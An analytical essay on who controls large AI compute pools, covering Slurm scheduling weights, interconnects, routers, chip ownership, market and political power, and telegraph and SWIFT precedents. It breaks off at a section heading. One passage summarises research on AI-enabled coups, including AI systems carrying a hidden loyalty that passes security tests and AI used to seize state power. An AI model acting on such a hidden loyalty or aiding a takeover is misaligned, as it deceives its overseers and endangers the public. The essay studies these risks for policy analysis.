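# Who controls large AI compute pools: scheduling, interconnection, access and the concentration of power

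## What the orchestration layer is and who runs it today

An AI compute pool is a set of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI) that an operator can allocate as one resource. A pool may fill a single hall or span several sites. Developers use pools to train models and then to run them. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers against a large body of data and can take months. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, as the typical operators of the data centres where both happen.

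The orchestration layer turns a collection of chips into a usable pool. It consists of the software, network control and access rules that determine who may log in, whose job starts first, which machines it gets and what happens when two customers want the same ones. A recurring worry in AI policy is that whoever runs this layer can shape how everyone else develops and uses AI. How far this is true depends first on what an operator can do to a job and how many operators there are.

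### Several systems under one name

"Orchestration" has no settled meaning. The OECD uses "orchestrate" for what software such as Nvidia's CUDA does to put a chip to work. When the payments company Stripe announced that it would buy the routing company OpenRouter, OpenRouter's head, Alex Atallah, used the word for managing many AI models at once. Four kinds of system affect whose work gets computing power, and people apply the word to all of them.

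The scheduler of a single cluster decides the order in which waiting jobs run and assigns them to machines. Slurm, an open-source program common at supercomputing centres, mainly schedules jobs that run and then finish. Kubernetes, an open-source system that began at Google, schedules packaged programs, many of which run continuously.

A cloud's control plane sits above individual clusters. It handles identity, permissions, configuration and routing for every customer, and it creates and deletes the rented machines on which a customer may run its own scheduler.

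Other software works across several sites or clouds. SkyPilot, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, searches a customer's cloud accounts for available accelerators at a good price and starts the job there. It can only use accounts the clouds have already granted.

Routers, finally, pass users' requests to finished models. They have no say over training.

These systems can be layered. A developer may run its own Slurm scheduler on machines that it rents through Microsoft's control plane, then sell access to the resulting model through a router. Microsoft can close the developer's account, but the developer decides the order in which its jobs run.

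### One training job, from request to result

A hypothetical start-up rents 1,000 accelerators for a month from a cloud company that keeps control of the scheduling.

The start-up's engineer submits the job with a credential, and the control plane checks who she is and whether her account has permission to run it. If the operator refuses the job at this step, none of the later steps happen. Even after admitting the job, the operator can suspend the account in week three, which can stop work that is already running.

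The next control is the quota, which limits how much capacity an account may hold at one time. An account with a quota of 500 accelerators cannot run a job that needs 1,000, even though the operator has not refused the customer. Price also matters at about the same stage. An operator can sell guaranteed capacity under a long contract and sell leftover capacity for less on condition that the operator may take the machines back, so the contract determines much of what happens to the job later.

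A job within its quota joins the queue, where the operator can delay it. SchedMD, which develops Slurm and now belongs to Nvidia, describes how Slurm orders the queue in its *Multifactor Priority Plugin* documentation. Slurm sorts jobs first by whether they can interrupt others, then by whether they have an advance reservation, then by the rank of the partition (a named group of machines) they requested, and only then by priority score, so the job with the highest score can wait behind a low-scoring job that has a reservation. Submission time and then job number break any remaining ties.

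The scheduler then picks particular machines. Two sets of 1,000 identical chips can perform very differently, since one may share a fast network in a single hall while the other is scattered across a site wherever machines were free. Whoever assigns the machines and the network path between them can therefore slow a job without refusing it. The customer keeps paying while the job makes less progress per hour, and would struggle to tell this from ordinary congestion.

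While a job runs, the operator records which chips are busy, how much power they draw and how much traffic passes between them, because it needs this information for billing and repair. The operator can use these records to work out the size and timing of a training run, even if it cannot read the data or the model.

The operator can also interrupt running jobs. Under Slurm, a high-priority job can displace a low-priority one. According to Niflheim's *Slurm job scheduler*, a guide to a research cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, the displaced job can resume when the high-priority job finishes, or Slurm can return it to the queue and start it on other machines. Training programs save their state at intervals, so a start-up whose job was restarted would lose the hours of work since the last save. It would lose far more if the operator also blocked its access to the saved files.

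### How one weight reverses a queue

The priority score shows most clearly how a policy becomes a number. SchedMD defines it as a weighted sum:

```
priority = site factor
         + W(age)         × age
         + W(association) × association
         + W(fair share)  × fair share
         + W(job size)    × job size
         + W(partition)   × partition
         + W(QOS)         × quality of service
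         + sum over resources of W(resource) × resource
         − nice
```

The weighted factors run from 0 to 1, and the administrator chooses the weights. Age measures how long a job has waited, up to a limit that the administrator sets. Fair share compares what an account has received with what the operator promised it. This lowers the priority of heavy recent users, but their jobs still run when machines would otherwise be idle. Job size favours either large or small jobs, depending on a setting. Association priority is attached to an account, partition priority to a group of machines, and quality-of-service priority to a class of job. Users can lower the priority of their own jobs with a number called "nice", but only privileged users can use it to raise a job's priority. The site factor is not weighted, and an administrator can set it directly.

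Suppose two jobs are waiting for the same machines. Job A is small, has waited nearly two weeks, and comes from a university group that has used little of its share. Job B is large, was submitted yesterday, and comes from a favoured customer in the top quality-of-service class. The jobs and their factors are invented, but the weights below come from SchedMD's sample configuration, which gives quality of service a weight of zero.

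| Factor | Weight | Job A: factor | Job A: points | Job B: factor | Job B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Fair share | 10,000 | 0.8 | 8,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Job size | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Partition | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Quality of service | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 9,500 | | 4,500 |

Job A goes first by a wide margin. If the administrator then raises the last weight from 0 to 10,000 and changes nothing else, Job A still has 9,500 points, but Job B has 14,500 and goes first. Any weight above 5,000 would have reversed the order. Waiting would not put the university group back in front, because even with age and fair share both at their maximum, Job A would reach 11,600 points, fewer than Job B already has.

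Actual sites differ about as much as the example suggests. DKRZ's *Slurm job priority calculation*, from the German Climate Computing Centre, describes a configuration in which age and fair share can each contribute up to 1,000 points. In SchedMD's sample, fair share can count ten times as much as age. The centre also rates its normal class of service at 0 and its benchmark class at 1. Both arrangements are legitimate. Users with access to Slurm's *sprio* command can check why a job is waiting by viewing the breakdown of its score and the weights behind it. Priorities matter only when machines are scarce, since on an idle cluster both jobs start immediately.

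### Why the links matter as much as the chips

Training requires accelerators to coordinate more closely than most computing does. In a common arrangement, groups of accelerators process different slices of the data, calculate how the model's parameters should change, and exchange and average their results before the next step begins. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes the result as thousands of accelerators acting as a single system.

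A thousand unlinked machines can run a thousand small jobs, but they cannot run one job that needs 1,000 linked accelerators. If that job takes 30 days, it uses 30,000 accelerator-days, or about 82 years on one chip. Usually one chip could not run it at all, because the model would not fit in its memory. A model with a trillion internal numbers, at two bytes each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, the accelerator that analysts use as a yardstick, holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 25 of them to store the model, and training needs extra memory on top of that.

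The speed of the interconnect, the set of links that lets accelerators work on one job, also limits how fast a training run can go. Suppose each step takes one second of calculation and a tenth of a second of data exchange. If the links become a hundred times slower, the exchange takes ten seconds and the whole step eleven, so a month's run takes ten months and the accelerators are idle for most of it. Engineers can reduce the delay by overlapping calculation with exchange, and there are methods for training over slow links, though they have drawbacks. But for an ordinary large run, a stock of chips counts as a pool only if the interconnect is fast enough.

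The type of workload also affects how easily a customer can leave a provider. Cruzes rates the portability of training as low, inference as medium and batch data analysis as high. These are qualitative judgments, and he works for Ciena, which makes optical network equipment, though he wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The ranking is still plausible. A company running inference can copy its model to a second provider and shift traffic gradually. To move partway through a training run, a company needs another pool of similar size, with similar links, to be available at that moment.

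### Routers and the case of OpenRouter

A router chooses which model handles a request, but owns no chips that it could withhold. OpenRouter gives software developers one connection to more than 400 models from over 80 providers. Stripe says the service evaluates each request and chooses a model based on task difficulty, price, speed and reliability. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day from over 10 million developers and companies. By October, the monthly total had reached about 790 trillion, or some 25 trillion a day, according to IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026), a Chinese news report that also dates the completion of Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter to November.

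Neither Stripe nor OpenRouter disclosed the price of the acquisition. Press reports collected in SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) range from more than $7 billion to more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at about $1.3 billion in May.

Buying OpenRouter gives Stripe some influence over which developers get business, because customers can leave the choice of model to the router. OpenRouter promises to treat every model equally, but that is only a company's promise about its own conduct. The information Stripe gains may matter more than this influence. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) argues that Stripe, which also owns the billing service Metronome, could see which models customers use, for what work and at what unit cost. This is an analyst's view of what the combination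 makes possible, and there is no evidence that Stripe has used it against anyone. Forrester also notes that the finance company Ramp launched a rival router on the day Stripe announced the deal. Because customers can switch routers or go straight to a model's developer, a router's owner is much better placed to observe usage than to cut anyone off.

### Who owns the chips, and who runs them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which publishes the fullest public figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in chips Google designed itself. Epoch calls all five companies hyperscalers,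 meaning that they run data centres at the largest scale, but Meta has no cloud division.

These are estimates, which Epoch builds from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. They add up chips in "H100-equivalents", a measure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases on the peak number of simple operations a chip can perform. The measure does not account for the links between chips. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are spread over many sites and uses, and nobody could put all of them on one job. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so shares from the end of 2025 are already going out of date.

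Figures by country differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch's ownership data group chips by the nationality of the company that holds them. The customs-based figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* count chips by the country where they end up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of large AI systems by host country. GZERO Media, citing research at Oxford University, counts AI computing hubs by the nationality of the company that runs them.

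| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power by owner's nationality, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | over 70% for the five largest companies alone | just over 5% |
| Share of computing power by destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% |
| Share of AI supercomputer performance by location, 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | about 75% | 15% |
| AI computing hubs by operator's nationality (GZERO Media) | 87 | 39 |

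The count of hubs overstates China's position because it gives small and huge hubs equal weight. The ownership count understates it because it leaves out smuggled chips and any computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate puts the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total. On every measure the United States is far ahead, and countries other than these two hold little. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, finds that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. GZERO Media makes a broader claim, that technology from the two countries controls 90% of global computing power.

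Governments hold a smaller share of computing power than they once did. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that industry's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

The companies that own, operate and use AI chips are often different. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both own very little of that hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, among others. Google DeepMind cannot use a large part of Google's capacity because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation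 worldwide at the end of 2025.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). That figure covers all cloud computing, not only AI, but unlike a count of chips, it reflects whose control plane customers go through. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft, for instance, rents some of its AI capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again. In that arrangement, the smaller cloud owns the chips, Microsoft decides whether the customer's account stays open, and the customer may well run the scheduler that sets the order of jobs.

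## The argument that control of compute brings power over AI, and the objections

Writers on competition policy, international relations and AI safety have each made part of the case that control of compute pools brings power over AI. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Developers need large compute pools to build and run leading AI.
2. They can use a pool only through its orchestration layer.
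3. Whoever holds that layer can refuse a customer's work, rank it behind other work, and observe it.
4. A customer who loses capacity cannot replace it quickly.
5. A lead in computing power compounds.

If all five premises hold, whoever controls the orchestration layer has more say over how other people develop and use AI than its share of the investment would suggest. The premise about refusing, ranking and observing follows almost directly from what an orchestration layer is. Whether lost capacity is slow to replace and whether a lead compounds are factual questions whose answers change with the market. A refusal would only inconvenience a developer that could find new machines within a week.

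*Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a guide from the AI Now Institute, argues that developers need large pools because competing in large-scale models eventually requires building one larger than the current best. It reports that the largest model from a university used 1% of the compute of the largest model from industry. The guide's market figures are now three years old. It also reports contrary evidence from OpenAI, which estimated that by 2020 better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a 2012 model by a factor of 44. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match an old model, but developers with large pools can use them too, so it is much less clear that they help a small developer catch up with a new one.

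Compute is also unusually easy to withhold. Sastry and colleagues observe that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few firms produce it. These properties make compute attractive as a tool of regulation, but they also let an operator meter and deny it with little effort. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of collective ownership, starts from their observation and gives this as the reason shared ownership is rare.

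Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how a company's lead might compound. Access to compute lets a company build better models, which attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. He reviews other people's research and does not measure how strong this loop is.

"Power over AI" can mean at least three things: market power, political leverage, or the seizure of a state by a small group. Claims about each require very different evidence.

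### Market power

Market power is the ability to set prices and terms that customers would reject if they had an alternative. Vipra and Myers West give the fullest account of market power in compute, starting from ownership and dependence rather than schedulers. They argue that compute shapes who can build AI, which kinds of AI they build and who profits from it.

They argue that the companies that can build AI are mostly those with a deal with a large cloud provider. Start-ups need cloud credits or contracts, and the providers offer leading AI developers deep discounts early, sometimes as part of an investment and before the developer has a product.

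The argument that control of compute affects what kind of AI gets built draws on the researcher Sara Hooker's idea of the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its other merits. Cloud companies that have spent heavily on hardware for large models have a reason to keep the field building large models. If this is right, control of compute can steer research even when no operator refuses a job.

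As for who profits, Vipra and Myers West point to services such as Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon sells access to other developers' models alongside its own. App stores have drawn complaints for the same arrangement because the store's owner can favour its own products. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that the large cloud companies can absorb short-term losses, and that demand for AI increases demand for their clouds. On this view, Amazon, Microsoft and Google do well whichever AI developer wins.

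Comparing compute with older infrastructure helps test the claim. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar explains why American railroads, though dominant, never captured most of the wealth they made possible. Regulators eventually held them to rates based on weight and distance, so they could not take a share of the value of the crops they carried. They also could not see which farms were most profitable, and they faced large obstacles to going into farming themselves.

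Kshirsagar argues that none of these limits binds the companies that host AI. No regulator caps their prices, and charges rise as a customer's product succeeds. Hosts can see from records of requests which applications are working, and Microsoft and Google already sell office software that competes with their customers' products. This is good evidence that a host could exploit its position, but weaker evidence that one has, because Kshirsagar describes what the records would allow and does not document a case of copying.

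In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) extend the same concern to applications, arguing that whether a few large companies or many entrepreneurs build future applications depends on who controls the underlying infrastructure.

Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for market power that has become more like government. He considers the risk greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody affected can get an effective review. By these criteria, a cloud company that a hospital could not leave, and that could suspend the hospital's account without explanation, would pose a greater risk than a much larger company with transparent rules and replaceable services.

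### Political leverage

A cloud operator has political leverage if it, or a state with authority over it, can change what another government or organisation does. The main theory of how networks give this kind of power comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They draw on research showing that large networks tend to develop a few hubs that are far better connected than everything else. A state with authority over a hub can use it against others in two ways, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. In the first, the state collects information from what passes through the hub, which amounts to observation power. In the second, it cuts an adversary off.

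To exert power through a hub, a state needs the hub on its territory and also laws and institutions that let it give orders to the hub's operator. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment messages. In finance, the United States and its allies could both monitor others and exclude them. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for making them cut off other countries. A state can therefore have the power to monitor others through a hub without the power to exclude them from it.

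Farrell and Newman write about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term more broadly, as an "actor" exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. That would cover a cloud company. But in the original theory, states give orders to the company that runs the hub. A cloud company may have considerable leverage over a foreign ministry that runs on its machines, but very little over the government that can fine it or jail its directors.

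Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman argue against, hold that global networks have several possible hubs and that unequal dependence tends to shrink as others fill the gaps. Nye also argues that countries whose systems are entangled hesitate to attack each other because they would damage themselves. How well these objections apply to compute depends largely on whether Amazon, Microsoft and Google count as three hubs or one. They are separate hubs for a start-up with a billing dispute, but effectively one for a country under American sanctions, because all three are subject to the US government's authority.

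Companies can also buy political influence without cutting anyone off from compute. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* recalls the trusts of the late nineteenth century, alliances of American businessmen that charged monopoly prices and often bribed politicians to look the other way. The comparison is relevant to AI because of the sums involved. The article cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63% of national income a year, against 2.24% for the railroads between 1870 and 1890. But any very profitable industry can buy influence, so the example of the trusts does little to show whether schedulers and control planes bring a special kind of power.

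### Seizure of power by a small group

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to run ministries and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check. If machines can do all these jobs and they obey one person, that person no longer needs anyone else's cooperation, and strikes and civil disobedience lose much of their force.

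AI systems could obey a leader openly, as when a head of state insists that military systems put his orders first. Or the head of an AI company might have its systems build a secret loyalty to him into their successors, which then pass security tests and are used in government.

Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access as a separate danger that does not require an army to have adopted AI first. They mean access to systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. If many groups had such systems, they could hold each other in check, but Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow. Rising costs, faster progress once AI can do AI research, and government centralisation could leave few leading projects. Inside each project, AI could replace the researchers who now need access to the best models,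 and executives could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

Compute matters to this argument in several ways. The cost of training limits how many projects can compete, and a leader can extend its advantage by buying more chips. A government might merge projects partly to combine their computing power. Senior staff can also use a company's computers for their own work.

Compute also sets the size of the artificial workforce, and here the authors give numbers. They use a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and they assume that 40% of this is usable:

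```
10⁸ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations per second
```

Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as a brain, the company could run the equivalent of 1 million to 10 billion human workers. The calculation assumes a kind of AI whose arrival is disputed, but even its lowest result is a million workers who don't need sleep.

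The paper's likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The argument needs extra steps to apply to a company that only runs other people's computing jobs. The company must have a leading model of its own or get control of a customer's. Suspending a developer's account stops the developer's model from running, but does not give the cloud company control of it. The company must then keep enough computing power from its rivals for long enough that none can match it. Finally, it must turn its advantage into force or political office before the courts, the army or its own engineers take the machines from it.

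Google, which runs a cloud and builds leading models, has already taken the first of these steps, unlike cloud companies without a leading model. Davidson and colleagues also say that all three dangers they describe depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025, when they wrote. Their argument about what would follow from such systems is careful, but there is almost no direct evidence for or against it.

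### What a cut-off costs

The harm from losing a compute supplier depends heavily on how long it takes to find a substitute. In a hypothetical case, two developers each rent 500,000 accelerators, fewer than half as many as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A supplier that provides 60% of one developer's accelerators closes that developer's account, and replacing them takes nine months. During that time, the developer's remaining 200,000 accelerators provide 1.8 million accelerator-months of computing (an accelerator-month is one chip working for one month), while its rival's provide 4.5 million.

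If the developer finds a full replacement sooner, after *t* months of searching, it loses 300,000 × *t* accelerator-months. The last column of the table shows how long a training run of 1.5 million accelerator-months would take if it started on the day of the cut-off.

| Months to find a substitute | Accelerator-months after nine months | Share of rival's total | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|
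| 0 | 4.5 million | 100% | 3 months |
| 1 | 4.2 million | 93% | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 3.6 million | 80% | 4.8 months |
| 6 | 2.7 million | 60% | 6.6 months |
| 9 | 1.8 million | 40% | 7.5 months |

The same action by a supplier delays a developer by about 18 days if the developer finds new machines in a month, and by four and a half months if it finds none for nine months. In the second case, its rival is halfway through a third run of the same size by the time the developer finishes.

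The later effect depends on whether the lead compounds. Suppose both developers have 500,000 accelerators again from the tenth month. After 18 months, the developer that fell behind has 6.3 million accelerator-months to its rival's 9 million, or 70%, up from 40%. The gap stays at 2.7 million and matters less as time passes. But if the rival used its head start to win customers and rents 600,000 accelerators from the tenth month, it reaches 9.9 million by month 18. The gap is then 3.6 million and keeps growing by 100,000 every month.

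The table is based on all the replacement machines arriving at once and having an interconnect as good as the old one, so it slightly understates the harm to the affected developer. Cruzes argues that nobody can move compute freely, because power, cooling, delay and reliability restrict where a workload can run.

Some evidence suggests that real searches for compute can be slow. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West described a long waiting list for H100s and reports that Microsoft was rationing access to its own hardware. Marciniak writes that the richest firms can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. These accounts show that queues exist, but they include no estimate of how many months a cut-off developer would wait, which is the most important figure for the argument.

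### Chip makers, power companies and free software

Companies that run the orchestration layer depend on suppliers further up the chain. When Vipra and Myers West wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was the only company making H100s, and they argued that it could decide whose chips came first. The chip designer Nvidia gave early or preferential access to the smaller cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, partly to keep the largest clouds from growing too strong. Microsoft then signed a deal potentially worth billions of dollars to use CoreWeave's machines. Nvidia had changed who held the compute pools, and Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud operators, had to adapt. Electricity suppliers also have leverage, because a training cluster can need hundreds of megawatts.

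These suppliers have more power than the operator in one sense, because the pool could not exist without them, but their power is slower or less selective. TSMC and Nvidia mainly decide who gets chips next year. A power company can cut off a building, but that stops every customer inside it. The operator can stop one customer's job today and leave the job on the next rack running, which would be useful to anyone who wants to put pressure on a particular developer.

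Another objection is that anyone can download Slurm or Kubernetes for free, so it seems odd to call either a source of power. This is a good reply to the claim that owning a scheduler's code gives control over the people who use it, but it has little force against the claim that operating the computers does. A developer whose account Microsoft has closed can install a perfect copy of Microsoft's scheduling software and still have no access to Microsoft's computers.

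Some of the software around compute is also hard to replace, such as Nvidia's CUDA, which has years of supporting code built around it. PyTorch, an open-source alternative that began at Meta, works on many makes of chip, but Vipra and Myers West note that it is not optimised for any of them. They expected switching away from CUDA to be at least moderately costly even once rivals had caught up.

### Several clouds

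Developers can protect themselves by multi-homing, or using several suppliers at once. If the injured developer in the example had split its 500,000 accelerators equally among three clouds, losing one would have left it with about 333,000. Over nine months it would have accumulated 3 million accelerator-months instead of 1.8 million, even without replacing the lost capacity.

Leading developers already buy compute from several suppliers. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing disclosed some $657 billion in infrastructure deals with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, according to *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. With suppliers of that size competing for its business, no single one could easily shut Anthropic down. But according to the same article, Anthropic cannot cancel $498 billion of these commitments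 even if it never uses the capacity, so walking away would be expensive.

Suppliers may also be less separate than they look. Marciniak points out that several competing models can run on the same cloud or the same make of chip. Clouds also rent machines from one another, so two of a developer's three contracts may be for machines in the same building. Using three American clouds doesn't protect a developer if the American government wants all three to refuse it service. Multi-homing is a strong defence against a supplier acting alone, at least for developers that can afford it.

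### A glut, and who survives it

The argument depends on compute being scarce. If companies have built too many data centres, compute could become a commodity that anyone can buy from the cheapest seller, and the time needed to find a substitute would fall towards zero.

Investors took the possibility of a chip glut seriously in November 2026. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq share index had lost more than $4 trillion in a week and that a leading fund of chip companies' shares was down 42% from its summer peak. However, a fall in share prices does not establish that there is a glut of chips, and Mint also reported that earnings were still relatively strong and that demand for capital equipment continued.

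Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the railroad era could increase concentration by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. He considers the market highly concentrated already. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) quotes his warning that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute. That figure looks too high for chips, given that the five largest owners together held an estimated 71%, though it is close to the three largest cloud providers' share of all cloud spending.

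The history of the railroads does support him on ownership. Kshirsagar recounts that the industry consolidated after the panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. Similarly, after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, surviving companies bought bankrupt ones.

The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* draws a different lesson from history, that leading firms often give way to upstarts when technology bubbles burst. Its example is electric lighting, where the biggest companies all changed hands. The two accounts can both be true, because an industry can be just as concentrated after a crash as before it, with different people in charge.

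AI equipment ages faster than railroad equipment. Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s is in use today, but Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years. A newcomer that bought a bankrupt company's machines would therefore be using old chips to compete against rivals with new ones, and he expects that only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could afford to keep replacing theirs.

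He may be underrating how the rapid aging of chips also makes it hard to stay dominant by hoarding them, since an owner that stops buying loses its lead within a few years. The spending is also straining the largest companies. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, said that AI infrastructure had for years relied largely on big technology firms' revenues, and warned of a growing reliance on complex and opaque finance. Common Dreams reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has had negative free cash flow for two quarters in a row.

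Smaller companies look even weaker. The same article cites the economist Dean Baker's report that CoreWeave has to pay 16% interest on its long-term debt. If CoreWeave failed, its customers might get cheap machines for a while and then have fewer companies to rent from. A glut would reduce the operators' power while it lasted. Wheeler's worry about what comes next seems reasonable, though the evidence for it is mostly analogy.

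### Customers who leave and states that step in

An operator that mistreats its customers should expect to lose them. Vipra and Myers West found that AI start-ups chose cloud providers partly out of fear that their supplier would compete with them, and some picked Oracle because it had no rival model at the time. Farrell and Newman likewise discuss the danger of overusing network power and how targeted states respond.

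The fear of losing business restrains a company that wants to keep selling, but how much depends partly on lock-in. A customer that has adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one provider will tolerate a lot before it switches. Customers also have to notice the abuse. They will notice a closed account, but they may never find out that their jobs wait a little longer in the queue or that the provider studies their usage. And the fear of losing business would hardly deter the plotters whom Davidson and colleagues describe, because someone about to take over a country does not need customers to renew next year.

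The last objection is that a state can seize a company's data centres. A cloud company's control over its machines depends on courts that enforce its property rights and contracts. Data centres are enormous, cannot move and depend on outside electricity, so they are easy to find and difficult to defend. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could use its compute to defy its own government, at least until the company has AI that could defeat a police force.

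The power to seize a data centre by force is much less help to governments and customers outside the country where it is located. A French ministry whose computing runs in Virginia cannot send French police to take control of the machines. Even in their own country, soldiers who seize a data centre gain the chips but not necessarily the passwords or the staff who know how to run them.

Seizure also leaves the pool intact under new control. Davidson and colleagues fear heads of state as much as chief executives, and advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks require it. In their example of a coup, the US government brings advanced AI development and compute under a single authority in 2030, and the man it appoints to run the project sends robots to surround the White House.

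## States and shared networks: British telegraph cables and SWIFT

Governments were using shared networks against other countries long before AI data centres existed. Britain did so with submarine telegraph cables before and during the First World War. More recently, the European Union and the United States have done so with SWIFT, the banks' messaging network. Both cases provide evidence on how quickly a state can exclude an opponent and how long the opponent takes to replace what it lost, which the debate about compute mostly lacks.

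### Who held the hub

Until 1907, cables carried all telecommunications between continents. In 1908 British firms owned 56.2% of the world's submarine cable network, compared with 19.5% for American firms and 9.4% for French ones. These ownership figures come from Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*, a chapter based on his history *The Invisible Weapon*.

Britain's commercial position was weaker than its share suggests, because two American companies, Western Union and Commercial Cable, owned the transatlantic lines, which were the busiest. Its political position was stronger because many foreign cables passed through Britain or its colonies. The dominant British group, Eastern and Associated, also controlled the Danish company that ran the land lines across Russia to China and the American company that ran the transpacific cable. Britain could therefore inspect, censor or ban other countries'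 telegrams, and first did so during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902.

The British also wanted a network that nobody could use against them. The All-Red Line, named after the colour of British territory in atlases, linked the empire through cables that, with occasional exceptions, came ashore only on British-controlled land. Its last stretch, across the Pacific, opened in 1902. Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One* describes a 1911 review by the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy. The committee found that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. Britain and its companies also owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables.

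About 2,400 financial institutions, by contrast, own Swift as a cooperative under Belgian law and elect its 25 directors. Banks founded it in 1973 to replace telex, and it connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. It carries instructions about money but does not hold or move the money. Swift allots shares and board seats by how much each country uses the network. The six countries with the most shares may propose two directors each, the next ten may propose one each, and the rest together may propose up to three. According to Swift's *Supervisory Board Nominations*, shareholders approved the members of a new supervisory board that includes independent directors in June 2026, subject to regulators' approval in October.

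Central banks from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, oversee Swift, with the National Bank of Belgium in the lead. The arrangement rests on memoranda of understanding and deals mainly with operational risks such as security and reliability, according to Financial Forum's *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)* by Nikolaï Boeckx, who heads the oversight work in Belgium. The overseers plan to put parts of the arrangement into Belgian law. The central banks of China, India and Russia belong to a wider forum that shares information about this oversight. Russia's membership did not allow it to veto the EU's order that Swift disconnect Russian banks.

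Britain's power over telegraph cables came largely from ownership and territory. The EU has power over Swift because the company is incorporated in Belgium, and that power would be much the same if Brazilian or Japanese banks held most of the shares.

### Cutting off an opponent

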